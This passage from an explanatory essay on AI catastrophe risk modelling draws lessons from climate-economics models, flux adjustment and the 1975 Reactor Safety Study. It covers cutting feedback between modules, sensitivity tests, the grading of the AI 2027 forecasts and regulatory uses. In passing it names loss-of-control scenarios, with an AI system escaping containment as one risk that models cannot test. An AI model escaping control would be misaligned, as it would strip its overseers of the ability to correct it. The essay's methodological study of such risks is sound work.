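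*Cutting feedback* prevents this. The builder estimates the first module from its own data alone, then passes the result to the second module and allows nothing to return. If *φ* stands for the infection rates and *θ* for the strength of the link with cancer, the two calculations are:

- full: *p*(*φ* | surveys, cancer data) × *p*(*θ* | *φ*, cancer data)
- cut: *p*(*φ* | surveys) × *p*(*θ* | *φ*, cancer data)

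A cybercrime model could have the same problem. Suppose incident reports suggest 1,000 successful attacks a year, and victims report total losses of $300 million. The damage module assumes that each attack costs $200,000, so those losses would imply 1,500 attacks. If the two sources seem equally reliable, the full calculation gives an estimate of 1,250. But if each attack really costs $300,000, the original 1,000 was right and the damage module has made the estimate worse. With the feedback cut, the estimate stays at 1,000 and the model predicts losses of $200 million. The builder can then tell from the $100 million gap between predicted and reported losses that something in the damage module is wrong.

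Cutting loses information. If the damage module had been sound, its evidence would have reduced the uncertainty about the number of attacks by about 30%. The result of a cut is also no longer coherent in the sense above, because a rational person who trusted both modules would use all the evidence. The cut distribution can also be difficult to compute. Plummer showed that the simple method in widely used software doesn't generally produce the correct one.

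Pierre Jacob and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2017 paper "Better together?" The full calculation makes the best use of the data when every module is right, but the cut version can predict better, though it doesn't always, when one is wrong. They therefore recommend choosing according to how well each version predicts the quantities that matter. Nobody can make this comparison for existential catastrophes, but the builder of a cyber model could make it using next year's attacks and losses.

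Many AI risk models contain cuts that nobody chose. A Monte Carlo simulation that only runs forwards passes uncertainty from early modules to later ones, and evidence about the later modules cannot correct the early ones. This protects a good capability forecast from a crude model of politics, but a serious accident, or several years without one, would leave the forecast unchanged unless someone revised it by hand. For each interface between modules, the builder should decide whether evidence may flow backwards and record the reason. If the builder is unsure, running the model with and without the cut will show whether the two modules' evidence conflicts.

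## What climate and reactor models show about errors between modules

Climate economists, climate physicists and reactor engineers have been joining modules for decades, and other people have found some of the errors they made in doing so. These cases show how much the errors changed the results, how long they lasted and what it took to find them.

### The slow climate in economists' models

An economic model of climate change such as DICE contains a small climate module, which turns emissions into warming so that the economic module can calculate the damage. Economists built these modules as simplified versions of climate science, and the two fields then developed their models in parallel. *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the two sets of models still agreed. It simulated a single pulse of carbon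 dioxide in the climate modules of six economic models and compared the warming with that in 256 climate-science models.

In the climate science models, most of the warming comes within about a decade and then persists, but in almost all the economic models it comes much too slowly. Economists give future losses less weight than present ones, so the delay makes the harm count for too little, and the resulting carbon price is too low.

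Dietz and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping DICE's economic module and attaching artificial climate modules in which warming eventually reaches the same level but takes five or ten times as long. Prices are in 2010 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Speed of warming | Best price in 2020 | Best price in 2050 | Best price in 2100 | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
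|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to climate science | $27 | $67 | $198 | 25 | 3.0 °C |
| Five times slower | $23 | $55 | $159 | 32 | 2.9 °C |
| Ten times slower | $18 | $42 | $123 | 40 | 2.7 °C |

With a tenfold delay, the recommended price in 2020 is a third too low. A reader would not notice the problem from the last column. The slowest version has the highest emissions in 2100 but the least warming, because much of the heat has yet to arrive.

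The error also affects conclusions about other modules. Economists have long argued about the discount rate. Switching to a lower one raises the 2020 price by 50% when the climate responds at a realistic speed, but by 68% with the tenfold delay. The mistake in the climate module would therefore lead a builder looking for the most important parameter to give too much weight to the discount rate.

A second fault is that in most of the economists' modules, oceans and forests absorb more of each extra tonne of carbon dioxide as the gas builds up, whereas climate science suggests they absorb less. Correcting this raises the best price by 10% in 2020 and 23% in 2100. In the published 2021 article, Dietz and colleagues conclude that both faults bias the price downwards.

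That conclusion applies when the model weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage. When the task is to keep warming below 2 °C, the same climate module in the 2016 version of DICE errs in the other direction, making climate policy look far too expensive. The simulated climate warms too slowly at first but too much later, so meeting the target requires a carbon price of $143 in 2020 and emissions below zero by 2050. With a climate module that matches the science, a price of $48 is enough.

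Errors can also partly cancel. Rickels (2021) ran DICE with the better climate module and found that the recommended price for 2030 rose by only about a sixth. The change was probably so small because the old module had opposing faults, and fixing just one of them could have made the price worse.

Changing the climate module can alter how a recommended carbon price moves over time, as well as its level. Lemoine and Rudik argued in 2017 that the price can start low because the climate responds slowly. Mattauch, Millar and colleagues replaced the climate physics in Lemoine and Rudik's model and found that the price should start high and rise at the rate of interest. Three members of the Mattauch team also worked on the comparison by Dietz and colleagues, so those two papers are not independent.

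Dietz and colleagues considered the climate modules easy to fix and supplied code for DICE. The 2023 version of DICE, released about thirty years after the first, adopted a carbon module based on the one they had recommended. Dietz and colleagues also accepted that the damage estimates and the discount rate matter, and nobody could fix those by copying a better module from another field.

### Flux adjustment

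A climate simulation joins a model of the atmosphere to a model of the ocean, and the two exchange heat and water at the sea surface. Researchers first tried joining them in the late 1960s, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Each model could give a realistic climate when its builders supplied the surface conditions, but the joined model often drifted away from the present climate.

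The cause was a small mismatch in the flux, the flow of heat or water across the surface. Suppose the atmosphere model delivers 10 watts per square metre less heat at some spot than the ocean model needs to keep its temperature steady. If nothing else changed, the top 50 metres of water would cool by about 1.5 °C in the first year.

*Flux adjustment* cancelled the disagreement between the atmosphere and ocean models. In the procedure described by Manabe, a pioneer of these models, the modellers ran the atmosphere model with realistic sea temperatures and recorded the flux it produced. They then ran the ocean model with realistic surface conditions and recorded the flux it required. Throughout the joined run, they added the difference between the two fluxes at the surface as a correction.

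This kept the simulated climate stable, but the correction corresponded to nothing in nature. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 notes that the correction did not necessarily conserve heat or water and was often as large as the models' own average fluxes. It also hid errors in the models and might have distorted their response to greenhouse gases, because correcting today's sea temperature does not repair the process that determines how the temperature will change.

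Schneider (1996), in *Flux correction and the simulation of changing climate*, sharpened the objection by considering a perfect model with perfect starting data, which would need no correction. If modellers still adjusted it to be in equilibrium under current conditions, as was then the practice, its errors would grow at first and then persist indefinitely. The real climate is already changing, and the correction would remove that change from the model.

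The 2001 report accepts that an adjusted model with realistic sea ice might be preferable to an unadjusted one without it. Sea ice reflects sunlight, so a model with far too little of it would give a wrong estimate of how much extra warming follows when ice melts. Researchers had found that adjusted and unadjusted models responded differently to greenhouse gases, but they could not tell whether the adjustment or the errors it masked caused the difference.

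Modellers improved the atmosphere and ocean modules until the two heat flows were close enough for some models to run for centuries without a heat correction. One was HadCM3, from Britain's Hadley Centre, whose sea temperatures were generally within 2 °C of observations after about 100 simulated years. Its adjusted predecessor, HadCM2, was closer to the observations, but the modellers had chosen the adjustment to produce that fit, and without it HadCM2 did much worse. Judging the two models by fit alone would therefore have favoured the one with the worse physics.

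Errors in fresh water were harder to fix than errors in heat. A sea that is too warm loses more heat to the air, which limits the error, but rainfall doesn't decrease when the sea is too fresh. A small excess of fresh water can therefore accumulate until it stops a major ocean current.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its review

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the risk from nuclear power plants in the United States. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes how Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed combining the probabilities of many chains of component failures. The study's event trees began with mishaps such as a broken pipe, and its fault trees gave the probability that each safety system would fail. For sequences that ended in a melted core, other modules calculated where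 the wind would carry the radioactive material and how many people it would harm.

The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The operating record was too short to confirm this estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, but even if the true rate had been twenty times higher, there would have been a 74% chance of no melts in that time.

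After complaints about the study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much. Their reasons included poor data, bad statistics, inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one stage of the calculation to the next, and failures with a common cause.

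A common cause of failure is an interface problem because equipment in separate fault trees can share a power supply or maintenance crew, or be exposed to the same fire. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and either is enough to cool the reactor. Both fail once in a million demands if the failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if they always fail together. In such cases the study often used the geometric mean of the two extremes, about 1 in 32,000, although no engineering fact about the pumps supports that figure.

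A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a few months before the study came out, showed how its methods could underestimate risk in some ways and overestimate it in others. The fire burned through cables serving many safety systems at once, an event whose probability would have been close to zero in calculations that assumed independent failures. But the operators improvised and kept the core cool, and the study's estimates had not allowed for that kind of adaptability. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced by the study's claim that fires and earthquakes contributed almost nothing to total risk.

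The reviewers struggled to follow any single calculation through the report, and considered this a serious failing because peer review was the best safeguard for such a complex work. The executive summary, which most readers relied on, included too little about the uncertainty. The nuclear industry's research institute, EPRI, generally agreed with the review, except about accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should and about whether the study's numbers were too high or too low. On the second point, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the numbers were probably too pessimistic, though they could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

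*NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (Hendrie, 1979) gave the commission's response in January. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable, according to a passage quoted by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. A history on the commission's website describes the effect on staff who used these methods as chilling, and the NRC might have neglected the methods for years.

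Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The study had also traced much of the risk in one type of reactor to a valve problem that operators had dealt with by 1978. Its ranking of dangers was useful even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the total risk.

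Later analysts replaced the geometric mean with estimates based on how often similar components in working plants had failed together, and the NRC collected these events in a database. If a tenth of the pump failures in the example had a shared cause, both pumps would fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the independent calculation implies. A large NRC study of five plants in 1990 used structured expert elicitation and carried the uncertainty through every stage. Reviewers outside the modeling team now check such models against published standards.

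### Pindyck's charge of false precision

The economist Robert Pindyck made a similar complaint about climate economics in 2013, calling integrated assessment models "close to useless" for analysing policy and arguing that they create an illusion of knowledge and precision. Modellers choose a discount rate, which has a huge effect on the answer, and a damage formula with little theory or data behind it. The 2016 version of DICE, for example, puts the loss at 2.1% of world income for 3 °C of warming and 8.5% for 6 °C, although nobody has observed a modern economy at either temperature. Pindyck thinks the possibility of a catastrophe is the main reason to act, and that the models provide no information about it. He later asked economists and climate scientists how likely very large losses were.

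John Weyant of Stanford University, who has organised comparisons of such models for decades, defended them in 2017 as a way to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and to compare policies under those assumptions. On this view, insight into how energy, the economy and the climate affect one another is worth more than the exact carbon price.

Weyant's defence fits the reactor study, where the ranking was useful but the total was not. It fits the climate case less well, because the delay in the economists' modules also distorted the insights, including how much the discount rate matters and whether a carbon price should start high or low. A comparison remains reliable despite an interface error only if the error affects every option in roughly the same way.

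Pindyck's alternative also has a drawback. An expert who gives one overall probability of a huge loss must still assume something about how fast the planet warms. If that expert shares the old misconception about the delay, nobody can find the error by testing a module.

### What carries over to AI

AI modellers also borrow simplified versions of other people's modules. They could test these as Dietz and colleagues did, by giving the original and the simplified version the same input. GATE's paper and documentation imply different values for how quickly software research gets harder, and comparing the two takes minutes. If spending stayed the same and software became 100 times more efficient, progress would run at about 60% of its starting pace under one value and 23% under the other.

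The equivalent of a flux adjustment is a parameter set to make the joined model match reality. GATE's starting share of automated tasks is partly such a parameter, since Epoch AI chose it to make the model's spending on computing match actual spending. The strength of the contest in Gan's model of competing companies is set in the same way. Such choices can be reasonable when there is no better evidence, but the resulting match does not test the model. The builder should also ask whether the correction would still hold after the change being studied, such as a tenfold increase in investment.

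AI modellers mostly lack data to check their modules against, whereas climate scientists have temperature records and reactor engineers have logs of failed valves and pumps. Data exist for some AI modules, including chip prices, benchmark results and reports of cybercrime. But no record shows how often a highly capable AI system escapes containment, or how rivals behave when one of them is about to build such a system. A builder can see when two modules disagree on these questions but cannot tell which is wrong.

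Expert judgment cannot fully replace such a record. Lewis and colleagues accepted that it can be accurate, citing racetrack betting odds, which match the results remarkably well over time. But bettors learn the result of every race, while a forecaster of AI catastrophe may never learn whether 5% was a better estimate than 50%. Where data were inadequate, the review advised the NRC to map possible accident sequences and state the limits of its knowledge, without pressure to quantify what it could not bound.

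Another difference is that AI modelers may have less time to correct errors. Physicists took about thirty years to do without flux adjustment, and the laws governing the ocean stayed the same throughout. An AI module can go out of date within months, so a team may still be correcting last year's version when developers release systems that behave differently. Attackers, unlike reactor valves, also look for paths that a model has omitted.

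Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers also have no complete blueprint of their systems, because training produces the inner workings. One response is to claim less precision. Jackson and colleagues describe how Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others adapted reactor methods to sort risks into broad bands and document the assumptions behind each one.

Reactor regulators also never relied on the joined model's result alone. They require plants to withstand certain accidents whatever their calculated probability, and Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they examined. An error between modules is less dangerous when another safeguard does not depend on the calculation. Touzet and colleagues think current AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees of this kind, so a regulator who used a joined model to approve an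 AI system would have less protection if the model were wrong.

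## Testing the joined model and deciding how to use it

A model of AI catastrophe is hard to test because only outcomes can show that it is accurate, and the point of building it is to avoid those outcomes. Jackson and colleagues accept this and suggest weaker tests. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work.

### Tests that need no new data

A consistency check takes hours. The builder confirms that each module receives the quantity defined in its written interface specification and that every published chart matches the model's output.

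Careful teams make such errors. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. One of its graphs, showing the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, contained an error. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that real progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph.

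The team's forecasters had also not agreed on what they were forecasting. The documentation implied that their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that some of them assumed no slowdown would happen. A modeller who trusted the documentation would have left slowdowns out of the joined model.

Modules that pass this check are consistent with one another, but they may share a mistake.

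The next test is sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs and records how much the result changes. The table below applies it to the three-module example, where the result was 5.7%. The last column shows the same analysis with the chance of failure after a fast handover set at 30%.

| Input | Value | Range tried | Result | Spread (points) | Spread if failure after a fast handover is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
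| Early date | 40% | 20–60% | 5.0–6.3% | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Fast handover if early | 70% | 50–90% | 5.0–6.3% | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Fast handover if late | 30% | 10–50% | 4.7–6.6% | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Failure after a fast handover | 10% | 3–30% | 2.5–14.9% | 12.4 | – |
| Failure after a slow handover | 2% | 0.5–5% | 4.9–7.3% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Failure after a fast handover matters most by a wide margin, but the ranking depends on the range given for each input. If an overconfident specialist had given 8–12% for that input, its spread would have been 1.8 points and it would have ranked third.

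Changing one input at a time also doesn't show what happens when several change together, and a common cause could push all five in the same direction. The result is about 1% with all five at the low ends of their ranges and 24% with all five at the high ends.

The third test uses the last column to check whether the ranking is stable. Failure after a slow handover ranks second in the original analysis, but it has the smallest spread of the remaining inputs if a fast handover is more dangerous. A team should therefore wait until it knows more about the first research project before choosing its second.

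Jackson and colleagues suggest testing stability with *Shapley values*, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose the chance of failure after a fast handover rises from 10% to 30%, and the chance of a fast handover in the late case rises from 30% to 50%. Together these changes raise the result by 12.6 points. Raising the chance of a fast handover adds 1.0 point if applied before the other change and 3.4 if applied after it, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.2 points. Raising the chance of failure accounts for the other 10.4. The builder repeats the calculation with each specialist's numbers and checks whether the ranking of the inputs changes.

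A stable ranking gives more reassurance about errors in the inputs than about errors in the structure. The date of automated research has little influence here partly because the graph has no arrow from date to failure. If that arrow was left out by mistake, the date will look unimportant whichever specialist supplies the numbers.

### Trials of one component

Researchers can use a trial to test one part of a model even when they can't test the whole. Jackson and colleagues propose using uplift studies this way, comparing the studies' results with the model's estimates before adding the data to the model. Once the builder has adjusted the model to fit a study, that study can no longer be used to test it.

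A small trial may be too imprecise to test a model's assumptions. Suppose a model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 25% to 40%. With 50 people in each group, a trial's estimate of the difference would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so it could easily fail to distinguish the assumed 15-point increase from no effect. With 400 in each group, the margin would be about 6 points.

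One trial has already corrected a component of AI 2027. The research organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on programming tasks, and experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use the early-2025 tools. AI 2027 had assumed a larger benefit at that date. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its starting estimate was too high because the trial's results were not yet available.

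Even a good trial of open-source developers may not apply to researchers at a leading AI company, and coding is only part of AI research. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project thought this implied a much smaller gain for AI software research as a whole, because experiments also need computing power.

### AI 2027 and what happened next

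The slowest test is to compare forecasts with events. Few forecasts that cover technology, business and competition together have been tested this way, but the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in February 2026. For each numerical prediction, the team calculated a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted.

| Component | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
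| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 | Behind pace at the end of 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

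Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 58–66% depending on how the team combined the categories. Without grouping by category, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the team did not want that subject to dominate. Counting from April 2025, the choice of method could move the start of the scenario's takeoff from about May 2027 (at a pace of 84%) to about April 2028 (at 58%).

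By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%. The team had meanwhile dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from the shorter list.

A single pace also assumes that all the components speed up or slow down together. Slowing the scenario down would not change a lead of 3–9 months into one of 0–2 months, and a closer race changes how much time a company can spend on safety. It also would not correct the mid-2026 section, in which China consolidates its AI projects. The team judged that this had not happened.

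Some of the errors were common among forecasters. In the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, participants also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 against an actual 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

The grading therefore tests the scenario's modules for capability, investment and revenue, and part of its module for competition. It does not test whether automated research leads to superintelligence, or whether a superintelligence would escape control. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a system is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The graders wrote the scenario themselves, but they published their predictions and grades in a spreadsheet that others can check.

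In November 2026, the speed-up of AI research went from looking well behind schedule to looking ahead of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating the company's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the main estimate, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their pre-October 2025 rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

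*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this component five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

The evidence for this reversal is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from inside OpenAI showing that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's benchmark trend would predict. The two findings can both be true, because they concern different companies and AI can greatly speed up research as an assistant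 without completing long projects alone.

An older forecast shows how one wrong component can spoil the total. Another reader of the AI 2027 grading quoted a retrospective on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. GATE uses Cotra's estimate of training needs. Both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices, but algorithms had improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Over five years, that is a factor of about 240 instead of 4. Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of one easy image-recognition task, while her model needed the rate at the frontier of AI. This interface mismatch was in the part of the forecast she had said she was least sure about.

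### Several models instead of one

In the discussions described in the September 2026 workshop paper, participants increasingly agreed that the field should expect to need several risk models, to serve different decisions and to show which assumptions matter. The 22 experts were mainly concerned with some loss-of-control risks and with catastrophic misuse through cyber attacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper leaves out harms such as job losses.

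Jackson and colleagues suggest *Bayesian model averaging*, which weights each model by how well it predicted what has since happened. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and a speed-up in AI research then occurs that had a 4% probability under the first model and 20% under the second. Their weights become 1/6 and 5/6. If the probability of catastrophe is 3% under the first model and 12% under the second, the weighted average rises from 7.5% to 10.5%.

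Reweighting can go wrong with joined models. The speed-up tested the two capability modules, but the new weights also favour the second model's safety module, which nobody has tested. Unless there is reason to think that whoever was right about capability is also right about safety, the builder should reweight only the capability modules.

Models that share assumptions can also agree without adding much evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) estimated when AI could replace a leading company's programmers by extrapolating three things: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters called a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. But all three methods fed the same larger model, and the same people chose the parameters. They acknowledged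 that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The forecasters' own median dates ran from November 2027 to January 2030, so the choice of forecaster probably mattered more than the choice of method.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If each method is typically wrong by two years and the errors are independent, the average of three methods is typically wrong by about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 1.9 years, which is hardly better than one method alone.

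Two models can be useful together even when they disagree about the size of a risk. In this invented comparison, model A is the three-module example. Model B uses the same dates and handover speeds but gives much higher chances of failure, which also depend directly on the date.

| Measure | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 26% |
| Delay AI, halving the chance of an early date | 5.0% | 21% |
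| Halve the chance of a fast handover | 3.8% | 20% |
| Better testing, halving failures after a fast handover | 3.4% | 16% |

The totals differ more than fourfold, but better testing ranks first in both models. If the measures cost the same, a funder could choose testing without settling the dispute about the total. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

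The agreement between the models depends on their shared assumption that companies do not react to better tests. If companies responded by handing research over sooner, and the chance of a fast handover rose to 90%, the risk with better testing in model A would be 4.7%, and halving the chance of a fast handover would be the better choice. A third model with competing companies would test the ranking more severely than ten more versions of model A.

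### Keeping a tested model up to date

A model that passed its tests last year may fail them now. If maintainers have a record of the assumptions behind each parameter, they can see which parameters a new event affects. Jackson and colleagues suggest watching incident databases, threat reports and logs of how attackers use AI systems for signs that an assumption no longer holds.

The AI Futures Project found an outdated assumption in its own code, which had treated the current rate of progress as if humans were doing all the research. This was harmless when AI contributed little, but it became less accurate as AI began to speed up the work.

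Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a model. A fixed schedule alone can leave a model out of date during rapid change and waste effort when little has happened. The November forecast shows the advantage of updating when new evidence arrives. The team had planned quarterly updates, but the forecast appeared five days after METR's assessment.

Frequent changes can also leave readers unsure what moved the result. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of AI's task length from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the required task length from three years to one. In a simple extrapolation, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The shorter doubling time reflects new measurements, while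 the lower requirement reflects a judgment about how impressive a recent AI system was. Publishing the effect of each change separately would let readers accept one and reject the other.

Someone other than the builder should run some of the tests. Workshop participants thought an organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should have no role in auditing it. They also favoured sharing a model's broad findings widely, while limiting detailed scenarios, parameters and parts of its structure to trusted technical bodies. Outside readers would still have to trust conclusions without seeing most of the evidence, as they do with METR's redacted assessment.

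### Matching the use to the evidence

The same model can be good enough for one purpose and unsafe for another.

| Use | What has to be right | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding disagreements | The definitions, and a structure both sides accept | Consistency checks and review by people on each side |
| Ranking research questions | Which inputs move the result most | Sensitivity analysis, with a ranking that holds for different specialists |
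| Comparing measures | The order of the effects, including people's reactions | Agreement between models with different structures, and trials of the affected component |
| Setting thresholds | The size of the risk, or a credible upper bound | All of the above, plus comparison with real incidents |
| Stating a probability of catastrophe | Every important route and the links between them | A record of outcomes, which does not exist |

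The first two uses don't require an accurate total, so an untested model can support them. A model of common cybercrime might eventually support thresholds, because attacks happen every year and maintainers can compare its predictions with reported losses. Even this comparison will be rough, since reported losses vary widely between sources. For a catastrophe with no precedent, a probability can only summarise what follows from stated assumptions and judgments.

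The law already encourages the harder uses. Under Measure 3.3 of the EU's code of practice, signatories that provide the most advanced general-purpose models are expected to carry out systemic risk modelling, and the code asks separately for risk estimation. It calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a particular risk model is good enough.

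California's Senate Bill 53 is more specific about harm, defining catastrophic risk through events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This gives modellers an outcome to estimate but does not set an acceptable probability for it. An estimate of average yearly damage, such as SaferAI's, does not give the chance that a single event causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Touzet and colleagues describe one way to use the models once policymakers have set an acceptable level of risk. Developers would build the models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the estimated risk with the limit before certifying an AI system. Alternatively, a developer could use the results as evidence in its own argument that the system is safe. Certifying systems this way depends heavily on the absolute risk estimate, so a regulator who chose it now would need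 a wide safety margin and requirements that do not depend on the model.

### A checklist for readers

A reader who is shown a single combined number can ask:

1. What exactly is the event, how large must it be, and by what date?
2. What does the number assume about the world, such as whether governments or companies slow AI down?
3. Is it a mean, a median or some other summary?
4. At each interface, did the specialists on both sides agree on what passes between them?
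5. Which inputs move the result most, and where did they come from?
6. How does the model treat estimates that share a cause?
7. Which components has anyone tested against trials or events, and do they include the ones that matter most?
8. If several models agree, do they share authors, data or assumptions?
9. Would the decision change if the number were three times larger or smaller?
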